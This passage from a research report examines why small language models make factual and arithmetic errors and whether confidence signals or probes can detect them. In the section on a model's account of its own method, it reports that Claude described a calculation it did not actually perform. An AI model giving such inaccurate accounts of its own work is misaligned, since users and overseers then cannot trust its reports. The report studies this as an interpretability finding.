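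Models can still answer wrongly when they have been given all the information they need. Another part of TrapQA consists of 500 questions about everyday choices in which the prompt states or clearly implies the deciding condition. Error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek. In a related example, the question is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, and many models recommend walking, although the car has to be there. The *Rough Going* reply is another example, since the model had already read the right passages.

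The most direct evidence on a small model is unusable because its reported figures are inconsistent. Yu and colleagues put invented facts about family relations, positions and numbers in the prompt and tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 165 questions. They report that the model failed 32 of the 36 questions whose parts it had answered correctly, or 88.9%, and conclude that it has trouble combining facts rather than finding them. But the rows of their table add up to 28 failures out of 36, or 78%.

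Even with the sum corrected, the table contradicts itself. For one kind of question about positions, it lists an overall accuracy of 97.0%, or one error in 33 questions, but 11 failures among the 12 questions that passed the check. For the other kind, it lists two errors overall but five failures among the six that passed. If the overall accuracies are right, at most 15 of the 36 questions (42%) can have been failures. The conclusion about assembling facts may still be correct, but this experiment doesn't support it.

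Karmim and colleagues cite earlier work in which models that failed to combine stored facts could still combine facts given in the prompt. Very small models may have more trouble doing this, because they scored low on some of Hsiao and Dutta's proofs even though every premise was stated. Supplied facts are likely to help a small model most when it only has to read one answer from the prompt and use it to find the next.

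### What writing out the steps repairs

Giving the model more room to reason greatly reduced failures on the historical questions. Yu and colleagues reran Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode on, which allowed up to about 16,000 tokens of thinking. The model corrected 23 (72%) of the 32 failures they could compare. It corrected 70% to 75% at each question length, but only four of the 32 failures came from the longest questions. The rise in errors with length also nearly disappeared. Failure rates were 29%, 19% and 23% for questions with four, six and eight facts, whereas without reasoning mode they were 57% for four facts and 92% for eight.

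Better recall can't explain this improvement, because stable recall fell from 87.7% to 82.3%. Qwen2.5-7B shows the same pattern. Telling it to work step by step cut its failures on four-fact questions from 70% to 39%, while its stable recall fell by 10 points. These results are the study's strongest support for the weak-reasoning explanation, because the model had to supply the facts from memory in both conditions.

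These results don't directly test the single-forward-pass explanation, however, because the standard prompt already invited one to four sentences of reasoning before the answer. They compare a little written reasoning with a lot, and the errors that remained under the standard prompt may include mistakes in sorting dates as well as late lookups. Ranking questions, which involve many comparisons, benefited most. With reasoning mode on, Qwen3 failed only 4% of them. It still failed 53% of the questions about what happened before or after a given event, but the Magna Carta example belongs to that group, so some of those failures may be correct answers missing from the answer key.

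Reasoning models also do better in other tests, but they still make mistakes. The compositionality gap in the 2025 study was 41% for DeepSeek-V3 and 31% for its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1. It was 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for o4-mini. In TrapQA, reasoning lowered DeepSeek's error rate from 37% to 11%, though Gemini did slightly worse with more thinking.

Writing out steps can also make a model answer more often when it is wrong. Yu and colleagues compared their standard prompt with one that asked for only an answer, using 122 of the historical questions whose facts Qwen2.5-7B had recalled reliably. Both prompts let the model reply that it had insufficient evidence.

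| Prompt | Right | Refused | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 19.7% | 25.4% | 54.9% |
| One to four sentences of reasoning, then the answer | 26.2% | 3.3% | 70.5% |

Asking for reasoning raised the share of correct answers by 6.5 points and the share of wrong answers by almost 16. In terms of the equation for confident fabrication, the brief reasoning slightly reduced the errors but sharply increased the model's readiness to answer. The experiment shows that a prompt can improve accuracy and still produce more confident fabrications. It covers only one model and a few sentences of reasoning, so it doesn't show what a long chain of thought would do.

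### From 7 billion parameters to 1 billion

*Composition Collapse* tests only models with at least 7 billion parameters, on some of the best-known facts in history. A model with 1 billion parameters differs from these most obviously in having fewer facts. In the test by Calderon and colleagues, Gemma 3 lacked 85% of the Wikipedia facts at 1 billion parameters and 23% at 27 billion. If a two-hop question needed two such facts, chosen independently, the smaller model would have both for about 2% of questions (0.15 × 0.15) and the larger one for about 59%. Real pairs are not independent, because a famous film usually has a famous director, but the smaller model could still have both facts for at most 15% of questions.

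Difficulty combining well-known facts also contributes to errors in models with 1 billion parameters. The 72% gap for Llama 3 1B is larger than the gap for any bigger version, although half the questions used to measure it are not factual and the test checked each hop only once. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* found the same weakness in its small models. No one has yet applied the double check of Yu and colleagues to models this small.

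By a rough calculation, supplying missing facts could correct many more answers than better reasoning could, as long as the model can combine what it reads. Suppose a model with 1 billion parameters gets 100 two-hop questions about ordinary Wikipedia facts and has both facts for 15 of them, the most that the Gemma result allows. If it fails to combine the facts in 72% of those, as Llama 3 1B did, it gets about 11 of the 15 wrong. If a chain of thought then corrects 72% of these errors, as it did for Qwen3-8B, the model gains about 8 right answers. That estimate is probably generous, since written steps made almost no difference to Llama 1B's overall score in the tests by Yang, Gao and Wu. For the other 85 questions, the model lacks at least one of the facts.

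## Arithmetic: which part of the calculation fails?

Arithmetic problems separate reasoning from stored facts better than questions about birthplaces do, because a few rules are enough to solve any of them. The separation is incomplete because a model can also memorise small sums. There are 10,000 ways to add two numbers from 0 to 99, and recording which of the 199 possible answers is correct takes about 7.6 bits for each. At the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured, the whole table would fit in about 38,000 parameters. But there are about 4 billion different pairs of five-digit numbers, and storing all their products would take more than 100 billion bits. A model with 1 billion parameters can store about 2 billion bits, so it can't get such products right from memory alone.

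### One problem and three wrong answers

Suppose a model is given this word problem: "A café sells 36 teas in the morning, 59 teas in the afternoon and 12 coffees. A tea costs £3. How much does the café earn from tea?" The right answer is £285. To get it, the model has to set up the expression (36 + 59) × 3, compute each operation, and carry the result of the addition into the multiplication. It can fail at any of these steps.

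| Task that fails | What the model does | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up | Counts the coffees too: (36 + 59 + 12) × 3 | £321 |
| Computing | Adds 36 and 59 to get 85, then multiplies by 3 | £255 |
| Carrying forward | Finds 95, but then multiplies 59 by 3 | £177 |

If the model writes out its steps, a reader can see which task failed. *FG-PRM* (Li, Luo and Du, 2024) sorts errors in written solutions into six types, three of which fit the café problem. Counting the coffees is a context inconsistency, because it conflicts with the question. Writing 36 + 59 = 85 is a calculation error, and using 59 in place of 95 is a logical inconsistency, because it conflicts with an earlier step. If the model gives only a number, all three errors look alike, so researchers have to test the tasks separately.

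### Testing set-up and computation separately

Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) did this in *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?* with Llama 3 models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models of 3, 7, 14 and 32 billion. Most of their results come from GSM8K, a set of school word problems that take two to eight steps.

The models received each problem in four forms. In one example, Weng earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes. In the whole problem, the model has to find her pay, which is $10. In the computation test, it only has to evaluate 12 × (50/60). In the set-up test with numbers, it reads the story and writes the expression without evaluating it. The set-up test with letters is the same, except that Weng earns $x an hour and works for y minutes, so the right answer is x × (y/60).

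When the models had to answer without written steps, they consistently made fewer mistakes in setting up the problem than in computing the answer. Cheng and colleagues show many of the scores only in charts, but they give numbers for the gain from written steps, which we can use to calculate an upper limit for some of the scores. Written steps raised Llama 3 8B's computation score by 64.8 percentage points. Since no score can exceed 100%, the model got at most 35.2% right without them. The table applies the same subtraction to the other models.

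| Model | Set-up with letters, no steps | Computation, no steps | Gain from steps: computation | Gain from steps: set-up with numbers | Gain from steps: set-up with letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 45.7% | at most 35.2% | 64.8 | 15.8 | 11.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 61.5% | at most 39.5% | 60.5 | 21.6 | 13.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | – | at most 48.8% | 51.2 | 21.6 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 76.8% | at most 41.8% | 58.2 | 11.6 | 1.3 |

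On average, written steps raised scores for computation by 58.7 points and scores for setting problems up with letters by only 6.7. (The paper's text gives 62.8 for computation, but in its table that is the average gain on the whole problem.) Cheng and colleagues conclude that a model that scores low without written steps may still be fairly good at setting problems up, and that the steps mainly help with computing.

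The letters test probably understates how much written steps help a model set up a problem. With steps, Llama 3 8B solved at least 64.8% of the whole problems but wrote the right formula for only 56.7%, so it must have solved some that it could not put into a single formula. One likely reason is that written steps let a model set up one operation at a time. Another is that it had seen some of the answers in training, a possibility the researchers raise.

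The marking of the formulas is also a little unreliable. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, checked whether each formula matched the key, and its verdicts matched the researchers' on 94% of 120 samples. But one example in its instructions treats xz × (1 − y)/100 as equal to xz − (y/100) × xz. If xz is 100 and y is 20, the first is −19 and the second is 80. Such errors can't explain the wide gap between set-up and computation in the larger Qwen models, but they make Llama 3 8B's lead of about 10 points less certain. The choice of letters mattered little, since random letters lowered the scores of the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models by only 3.5 and 4.7 points.

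### Long expressions and single operations

The result partly reverses on easier problems. SVAMP is a set of word problems that need only one operation, some with irrelevant numbers added. On SVAMP, even the Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters did well at computing the answer, often better than at setting up the problem.

A likely explanation is that the computation test on GSM8K also tests whether a model can carry results forward. To evaluate an expression with several operations without writing anything, a model has to hold the result of one operation inside the network and use it in the next, which a single operation doesn't require. Llama 3 8B's results on another set of problems fit this explanation. It got only 16.5% right on short stories with two operations and numbers of at most 50, such as one about a collector who buys some stamps and loses others. The running totals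 in the study by Sinha and colleagues showed the same weakness over many turns.

So when a model with 1 billion parameters gets the café problem wrong, the error may come as much from setting up the calculation as from the addition. Setup is also the harder part of some advanced problems. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* found that a list of goals helped Qwen3-8B with competition problems, but adding the intermediate answers brought no further improvement. The finding that computing is the weak point therefore applies mainly to school problems with several operations that a model has to answer immediately.

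### What a calculator or a program repairs

The set-up test with numbers in effect gives the model a calculator. The model writes an expression, and a mathematics program checks whether the expression has the right value. Models did far better on this test than on the whole problem, so a calculator would have corrected many of the answers they got wrong without written steps.

How much a calculator helps depends on what the model enters into it. If the model enters the whole expression, (36 + 59) × 3, it no longer has to compute or carry anything, so it avoids both £255 and £177. If it enters one operation at a time, it gets 95 for the addition but can still enter 59 × 3 next and get £177.

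Generated code avoids errors in copying an intermediate result. In program-aided language models, a 2023 method from Luyu Gao and colleagues, the model writes a short program and an ordinary interpreter runs it. The program can store the sum under a name such as "teas" and multiply "teas" by 3, so the interpreter carries the number forward and the model doesn't have to copy it. The model can still use the wrong name.

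Neither tool corrects a wrong set-up. A model that counts the coffees will get £321 from a calculator, and anyone who checks the arithmetic will find it correct. If the question left out the price of tea, no expression would be right, and the model should refuse to answer.

### How a model adds in a single pass

Set-up and computation also happen at different depths inside the network. Cheng and colleagues traced both in Llama 3 8B, using stories that called for one operation, such as addition. The operation appeared at the last token of the question at about layers 13 and 14, and the two numbers arrived at about layers 15 and 16. The network computed the answer from about layer 18.

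To check this, the researchers took the activations from a story about x − y and inserted them at the middle layers while the model was processing a story about 5 + 3. The model then favoured 2, the answer to 5 − 3, so it had applied the subtraction from the first story to the numbers in the second. Qwen2.5 7B and 14B went through the same stages at later layers.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied the calculation itself in Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters. They found that the models rely on many neurons that each respond to a simple pattern, rather than on a general method like the one children learn at school. For 226 − 68 = 158, one neuron is active because the result lies between 150 and 180, and others respond to features such as an even first number. Many of these neurons slightly raise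 the probability of every answer that fits their pattern. The right answer usually ends up with the highest probability because it fits the most patterns.

In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of the total, were enough for this. Switching off all the neurons for one pattern cut accuracy on the matching sums by an average of 29 points, from about 95%. One reason accuracy didn't fall further is that each sum fits several patterns. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 neurons per layer that matched a particular sum made the model fail almost every time.

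### Numbers as positions on dials

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked at how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B represent the numbers. They found that the activations for a number a fit a combination of a straight line, which tracks its size, and four circles, which work like dials with 2, 5, 10 and 100 positions. On a dial with T positions, the number a sits at the angle

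angle = 360° × a / T

Each position takes two numbers, the cosine and sine of its angle, so the whole representation takes nine. At the best layer of GPT-J, inserting this nine-number summary steered the model to the right sum about 86% as strongly as inserting the full activations.

Adding two numbers then means adding their angles. On the 10-position dial, 36 is at 216° and 59 is at 324°. The angles add up to 540°, which is one full turn plus 180°, the position of every number that ends in 5. The table gives the angles for 36 + 59 and for two wrong answers.

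| Dial | 36 | 59 | 95 (right) | 85 (wrong) | 105 (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | 0° | 180° | 180° | 180° | 180° |
| 5 positions | 72° | 288° | 0° | 0° | 0° |
| 10 positions | 216° | 324° | 180° | 180° | 180° |
| 100 positions | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 306° | 18° |

Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the middle layers of GPT-J build the angles of the sum and the later layers turn them into an answer. They suspect the network uses identities such as cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β to combine the angles, but they could not isolate that calculation. Their account fits Llama 3.1 8B less well than the other two models.

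The method Kantamneni and Tegmark describe is compatible with much of what Nikankin and colleagues found. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 could be reading the 10-position dial, and one that responds to a range could be reading the line or the 100-position dial. Nikankin and colleagues think such repeating patterns are only part of the mechanism, and Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that a model may combine their method with others.

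Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar split in Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose size the company has not published. When the model adds 36 and 59, one path estimates that a number near 36 plus a number near 60 is about 92. Another path adds the final digits, 6 and 9, to get a sum that ends in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

### How 36 + 59 becomes 85

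This arrangement makes it especially easy to get an answer that is off by exactly 10. Suppose the last digit is right, but the estimate of the size is 88 instead of 92. Any estimate between 90 and 100 leads to the correct answer, 95, but the nearest number to 88 that ends in 5 is 85. The table of angles leads to the same conclusion. Three of the four dials have identical readings for 85, 95 and 105, so these answers differ only on the 100-position dial and the line.

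When GPT-J gets an addition problem wrong, its answer is often off by exactly 10. It correctly answered 80.5% of the 10,000 possible sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. Of the wrong answers that were numbers, 45.7% were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high.

A forgotten carry would also turn 36 + 59 into 85, since 3 + 5 is 8 and 6 + 9 ends in 5. But a carry is only needed when the last digits add up to 10 or more, and Kantamneni and Tegmark found that such sums were not significantly more common among the answers that were 10 too low than among the other errors. This makes forgotten carries unlikely as the main cause, though a non-significant result can't rule them out. The researchers conclude that GPT-J goes wrong when it turns the angles into an answer. In its final layers, it strongly promotes 85 and 105 along with 95, and it is slightly biased toward smaller numbers, which would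 explain why the low answers are more common.

Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 right and 50 wrong answers from Llama 3 8B and reached a similar view of its errors. On average, the wrong sums had slightly more matching neurons than the right ones, but those neurons gave the right answer a little less support in total. In both studies, the model seems to have most of what it needs and to choose the wrong number by a small margin.

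### A model's account of its own method

When asked how it got 95, Claude described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens, but its internal calculation didn't work that way. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from human-written explanations but had to develop its own way of adding. So if a model gives 85 and then says it added column by column, that explanation is poor evidence of where it went wrong.

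The mismatch is sometimes greater. When a problem required the cosine of a large number, Claude claimed to have calculated it, but the researchers found no evidence of a calculation. In another problem, involving the square root of 0.64, the written steps did match what happened inside the network. Unlike an explanation given afterwards, steps that a model writes before its answer can affect that answer, because the model processes them as input.

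### Why long products go wrong after the first digit

Multiplying long numbers produces a different pattern of errors. In *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily*, Gambardella, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2024) had Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Mistral-7B multiply numbers without writing out the steps. They ran each problem many times while randomly switching off small parts of the network, and treated consistent answers as a sign of confidence.

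For 592 × 392 = 232,064, both Llama models confidently gave the correct first digit. They gave the correct last digit in only about 20% of runs, although 2 × 2 is enough to find it. The researchers then supplied the correct earlier digits and asked for only the last one. The table shows the average confidence in the correct digit across ten problems, each multiplying two five-digit numbers.

| Model | First digit | Last digit | Last digit, given the correct earlier digits |
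|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.86 | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.99 | 0.22 | 0.55 |

In principle the first digit is the hardest, because carries from every other column can change it. For example, 316 × 316 is 99,856, but 317 × 317 is 100,489. Usually, though, rounding the two numbers before multiplying is enough to get the first digit right. Gambardella and colleagues think the models do something like 600 × 400 = 240,000, which also starts with a 2.

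Rounding doesn't help with the middle digits. In 47 × 86, the last column is 7 × 6 = 42, so the last digit is 2 and 4 carries over. The tens column is 4 × 6 + 7 × 8 + 4 = 84, which gives a 4 and carries 8. The hundreds column is 4 × 8 + 8 = 40, so the product is 4,042. Leaving out the first carry would give 80 in the tens column and an answer of 4,002. On paper, people work from right to left so that each carry is ready when they need it, but a model writes from left to right, so it has to work out the carries before it writes the digits that depend on them. The wrong answer 4,062 from the beginning of this report has the right first and last digits but the wrong tens digit.

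Carrying can't explain the errors in the last digit, which doesn't depend on any carry. At the sixth and last digit of 592 × 392, the most common output from both Llama models was to end the answer, so they often stopped a digit too soon. The correct earlier digits may help partly by making it clear that one more digit should follow. Gambardella and colleagues suggest instead that the network's internal state differs after a wrong digit and that the model then continues in the same faulty way. Their experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

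The low confidence also matters for the silence factor. The last digit varied a great deal across these runs, but a single reply would print whichever digit came up, with no sign that it was less reliable than the first digit. The next section covers whether probes can detect such errors.

### How tokens divide the numbers

GPT-J has a single token for each whole number up to 361, Pythia-6.9B up to 557 and Llama 3.1 8B up to 999. For 36 + 59, these models produce the entire answer at once, so an error in the size can make them answer 85 instead of 95. A model that gives each digit its own token, as Qwen models and Gemma 2 do, has to write the 9 first, so it must include the carry from 6 + 9 before it writes the 5. If it doesn't, it writes 8 and then 5, which is the same wrong answer.

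Larger numbers cause trouble for models with three-digit tokens. If the groups start from the left, 999 is one token but 1000 becomes two, "100" and "0". The first token then begins at the hundreds place in one number and the thousands place in the other, so the model needs the number's length to determine each token's value.

Llama 3.1 8B got 98.0% of the two-digit sums right, compared with 80.5% for GPT-J and 77.2% for Pythia-6.9B. Tokenization is unlikely to explain the difference, because all three models have a single token for every number in these sums. Llama is the newest of the three. To measure the effect of tokenization, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models that split numbers into tokens differently.

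The findings about addition may not apply to models that give each digit its own token. Nikankin and colleagues warn that these models may work differently, since the methods people use depend on separating the digits. Kantamneni and Tegmark make a similar point about Gemma 2 9B, which needs some extra way to combine a number's digits. Many current small models use single-digit tokens, including the Qwen3.5 models that Bolton and colleagues tested on multiplication.

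### What written steps change

Writing out the steps replaces one hard calculation with several easy ones. A model can split 47 × 86 into 47 × 80 = 3,760 and 47 × 6 = 282, then add them to get 4,042. Each result becomes part of the model's input, as with the intermediate answers to a multi-hop factual question, so the model doesn't have to compute all the carries in a single pass.

Tests by Yang, Gao and Wu showed that writing out the steps helps small models a great deal in mathematics. Newer models can do more without written steps. Qwen3.5-0.8B, released in 2026, correctly solved most of the multiplication problems set by Bolton and colleagues. Their test included short and easy products, so its results aren't comparable with the five-digit results for Llama 2.

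A model that writes out the steps of the café problem can still make the mistake of counting the coffees. Each line also adds a chance for error, such as copying 95 from the previous line as 59. Calculation errors were the most common flaw in the steps that Advani sorted by hand. Small models therefore still miscalculate when they write out their work, though the gains in accuracy indicate that they do so much less than when they answer at once.

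### Weak reasoning, poor lookup or missing procedure?

A model that answers £321 had every number it needed but combined the wrong ones, so the error comes from weak reasoning. Setting up a calculation sometimes also requires a fact that the question doesn't state. To find Weng's pay, a model must know that an hour has 60 minutes. If it used 100 instead, the error would come from missing knowledge.

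The £255 answer looks more like a poor lookup. The experiments on GPT-J and Llama 3 8B suggest that the model usually has the pieces of a two-digit sum but doesn't pick out the right number clearly enough. Much the same happens with a fact that a model has stored too weakly to recall every time. More training on such sums might strengthen the right answer, and a calculator would make the lookup unnecessary, but neither would improve the model's reasoning.

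When a model has to calculate a long product in a single pass, the problem is closer to a missing procedure. Rounding gives the first digit, but there is no sign that the models can reliably work through the columns and carries before they start to write. The same model may be able to write out long multiplication correctly, so the error can disappear when the prompt allows steps.

The £177 answer is weak reasoning in this report's sense, because the model did each operation correctly but lost the intermediate result. Better recall of sums would not prevent this error, and a calculator would prevent it only if the model entered the whole expression.

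## Can small models tell when they are wrong?

A model that answers £321 to the café problem could still warn the user if its outputs or its network contained a sign that the answer was doubtful. If a small model has such a sign but gives no warning, the cause is not a failure to detect the error. Researchers have looked for signs of error in token probabilities, repeated answers, stated confidence and the network's activations.

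### Token probabilities and repeated answers

The most discouraging result on token probabilities comes from Mudgal, who tested models with fewer than 3 billion parameters on five multiple-choice and yes-or-no tests. Mudgal used seven pairs of models, each with a small model and a larger one that could take over doubtful questions. Mudgal reports that in 32 of the 35 combinations of pair and test, the small model's average token entropy was below 0.01 bits, whether its answers were right or wrong.

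Repeated sampling seemed to reveal more. In the earlier example with the samples D, A, B, D and C, the semantic entropy was 1.92 bits (−0.4 log₂ 0.4 − 3 × 0.2 log₂ 0.2), but the token entropy was zero. Mudgal puts the probability of each token above 0.999, which is hard to reconcile with these samples. If D had a probability of 0.999, the chance of drawing exactly two Ds in five samples would be about one in 100 million.

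Averaging doesn't explain the mismatch either. One doubtful letter adds little to the average of a long reply, but even over 128 tokens, the length of the longest replies, 1.92 bits still average 0.015 bits per token. Five samples give only a rough estimate of the true spread, but even 1 bit would average 0.008 bits per token.

The program that sorted the answers may be part of the explanation. In another example, Mudgal reports a semantic entropy of 1.371 bits for a yes-or-no question. Two groups can give at most 1 bit, while five replies split three, one and one give 1.371. The program must have put at least one reply in a group that was neither yes nor no, so some of the measured disagreement may come from the format of the replies.

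The 35 combinations also include only four different small models, some of which appear in several pairs. Each combination used only 20 to 50 questions, so the results could vary a lot by chance. Working alone, SmolLM2-360M scored 70% on a test in one set of runs and 40% on the same test in another.

Token entropy does give a weak signal of error in slightly larger models. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal tried a rule that withheld an answer if its token entropy was more than one standard deviation above the average. Across their four models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, the rule withheld about 20% of the wrong answers and 8% of the right ones. This difference suggests that Mudgal's near-zero figures may be due more to the measurement than to the models' size.

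Mudgal's evidence for semantic entropy is also weaker than it looks. In the main result, accuracy rose by as much as 50 percentage points when questions with high semantic entropy went to a larger model. But sending questions to a better model raises accuracy even if they are chosen at random. The same small model gained 26 points on average with one larger model and 3 points with another, although the signal was the same. Mudgal doesn't report a comparison with random selection, which would show how much semantic entropy contributed.

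The cut-off in the D, A, B, D, C example supports the same conclusion. Mudgal set it at 1.343 bits, the average semantic entropy of the practice questions that the model got right. So the samples disagreed nearly as much on those questions as in the example. There were only 15 practice questions, and the model scored 24% on this four-option test, so the cut-off is probably based on about four right answers, most of them lucky guesses.

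Gemma 3 1B got 35% to 60% of its answers wrong, depending on the test, and its samples agreed even when they were wrong. Commercial models have the same weakness. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found a positive correlation between consistency and correctness in all twelve combinations of model and test it examined, but none above 0.6. When a model it calls "nano" answered the science questions in GPQA, half of its answers had a consistency score of at least 0.8, and half of those consistent answers were wrong.

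### Does the answer survive an extra option?

Second Guess, a two-prompt test by Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, can also reveal doubt without many samples. It withholds the model's original answer if the model chooses anything different on the second prompt. The idea is that a model will pick a stored answer both times but will often switch if it is guessing.

The table adds up the published counts for the four models before any further training. Its last column gives the AUROC when the change is used as a yes-or-no signal of error. CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge, QASC contains science questions that require combining two facts, and SuperGPQA covers graduate-level subjects.

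| Test | Wrong answers that changed | Right answers that changed | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 32 of 86 (37%) | 24 of 314 (8%) | 0.65 |
| QASC | 41 of 125 (33%) | 25 of 275 (9%) | 0.62 |
| MMLU-Pro | 101 of 184 (55%) | 38 of 216 (18%) | 0.69 |
| SuperGPQA | 148 of 249 (59%) | 62 of 151 (41%) | 0.59 |
| All four | 322 of 644 (50%) | 149 of 956 (16%) | 0.67 |

Half of the 644 wrong answers were unstable, with 301 changing to another substantive option and only 21 to the extra option, "I don't know". These changes were a sign of error that the models' replies did not express. A program that detects changes could therefore stop half of these errors, whereas the models stopped about 3% by choosing "I don't know".

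The signal separates guesses from stored answers better than it separates wrong answers from right ones. If a model picked at random each time, its lucky right answers would change as often as its wrong ones. This probably explains why so many right answers changed on SuperGPQA, where the models scored 32% to 41% and random guessing would score 25%. The extra option also appeared at a random position, which could shift the letters of the other options. A model that tends to pick a particular letter would then change its answer for that reason alone.

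Second Guess does not withhold any of the 322 wrong answers that stayed the same, and it withholds 149 right ones. Of the remaining answers, 71% are right, compared with 60% at the start.

Asking the models directly whether their answers were correct gave very uneven results. In the same study, each model saw its own answers again and accepted or rejected each one. Based on the published rates, Mistral-7B accepted 399 of its 400 answers, although more than 170 were wrong. Qwen3-4B rejected only 15, all of them wrong, but accepted 125 other wrong answers. Llama-3.1-8B rejected 129, about half of which were right.

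The paper's composite risk should count right answers that were rejected as failures, but for direct questioning it equals the plain error rate in every row. Counting those rejected answers cuts direct questioning's average improvement from 7.7 percentage points to about 2. Second Guess improved composite risk by 10.8 points, so its lead over direct questioning is larger than the paper claims.

### The confidence that models state

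In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) asked eleven models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters to answer questions and state their confidence from 0 to 100. Two of the models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-14B, exceed this report's size limit for small models. The questions came from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and TruthfulQA, whose wrong options reflect common misconceptions.

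In the version of TruthfulQA that Shen used, the right option came first in all 817 questions, so a program that always chose the first option would have scored 100%. Shen found this before running the tests and shuffled the options.

The models' stated confidence hardly depended on their ability. Median confidence was between 80% and 100% for every combination of model and test, even where accuracy was below 25%. Larger models were better calibrated mainly because they were more accurate at the same level of confidence.

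Developers can correct overconfidence by applying a formula to the model's stated confidence. A common method, temperature scaling, raises the odds of being right to the power 1/T, where T is a calibration temperature unrelated to the sampling temperature. A confidence of 90% means odds of 9 to 1. With T = 2 the odds become 3 to 1, or 75%, and with T = 100 they become about 1.02 to 1, or 50.5%. No value of T brings the confidence below 50%, so the method can't calibrate a model whose stated confidence is 90% but whose answers are right 25% of the time.

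Platt scaling, another standard method, can also multiply or divide the odds by a constant. For example, dividing odds of 9 to 1 (90%) by 27 gives 1 to 3 (25%). On the science questions, temperature scaling lowered Gemma 3 1B's calibration error from 0.687 only to 0.262, while Platt scaling lowered it to 0.030.

Neither method makes the model better at detecting errors, because both keep the answers in the same order of confidence. Suppose a formula turns every 95% into 40% and every 90% into 30%. Withholding answers below 35% on the new scale then removes the same answers as a cut-off between 90% and 95% on the old one. Shen proves that this holds for any strictly increasing formula. Every cut-off on one scale has an equivalent on the other, so the AUROC and the possible trade-offs between answers given and errors made stay the same.

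| Model | Test | Right | Calibration error, before | Calibration error, after Platt scaling | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | TruthfulQA | 22.4% | 0.631 | 0.060 | 0.477 |
| Gemma 3 1B | ARC | 25.5% | 0.687 | 0.030 | 0.516 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | TruthfulQA | 41.6% | 0.425 | 0.036 | 0.468 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ARC | 75.8% | 0.164 | 0.027 | 0.538 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ARC | 87.9% | 0.043 | 0.026 | 0.579 |
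| Gemma 3 12B | ARC | 89.2% | 0.068 | 0.051 | 0.509 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | ARC | 91.8% | 0.023 | 0.033 | 0.655 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | TruthfulQA | 78.5% | 0.129 | 0.071 | 0.629 |

None of the nine models under 10 billion parameters had an AUROC above 0.581 on either test. More accurate models aren't necessarily better at detecting their own errors. Gemma 3 12B got 89% of the science questions right but was hardly better than chance at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

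Shen then asked when a model could safely answer by itself and pass only the doubtful questions to a person. For each of the 22 combinations of model and test, Shen looked for a cut-off in the model's confidence at which it could be certified, with 95% statistical confidence, that no more than 20% of the answers given would be wrong. Shen could certify a cut-off for three combinations, and for none when the limit was 10%.

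The small practice set makes certification hard. The procedure had 200 questions with known answers for each combination, and it had to allow for trying many cut-offs, since one might look good by luck. With 20 possible cut-offs, a model that answers all 200 questions passes the 20% limit only if it makes at most 24 errors (12%), and the 10% limit only if it makes at most 8 (4%). The best model in the study was wrong on 8.2% of the science test questions.

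Answering fewer questions doesn't necessarily help, because a smaller set gives weaker evidence of a low error rate. A model that answers only the 50 questions it is most confident about must make no more than 2 errors to pass the 20% limit, and it can't pass the 10% limit even with no errors. A model can overcome this only if its confidence scores filter out most of its errors, and an AUROC near 0.5 means they don't.

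| Certified combination | Questions answered | Wrong among those answered | Wrong if it answered everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B on ARC | 99.8% | 8.1% | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B on ARC | 93.3% | 10.8% | 12.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B on TruthfulQA | 43.6% | 14.2% | 21.5% |

The two ARC results mostly reflect accuracy, since both models were well under the 20% limit before they withheld any answers. Only Qwen2.5-14B on TruthfulQA needed its stated confidence to get under the limit, and that model is not small by the definition used here. Each certificate also applies to only one kind of question. When Shen used cut-offs from the science questions on TruthfulQA, all five models tested exceeded the 20% limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points before calibration.

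Error detection can work much better on math problems solved in written steps. *One Axis, No Brake* (2026) measured the best signal available in ordinary use on 200 questions per model and test. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the signal's AUROC was 0.85 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.69 for Llama-3.1-8B. On MATH, a set of harder competition problems, it fell to 0.58 for Qwen and 0.62 for Llama.

### Signs of arithmetic errors inside the network

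A model's activations may contain information that doesn't appear in its reply. Researchers look for it by training a probe, a simple classifier that uses the activations to predict a property such as whether the answer is wrong. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) did this mainly with Gemma 2 2B in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*. They had the model add two three-digit numbers with a total below 1,000 and recorded its activations at the equals sign, just before it wrote its answer.

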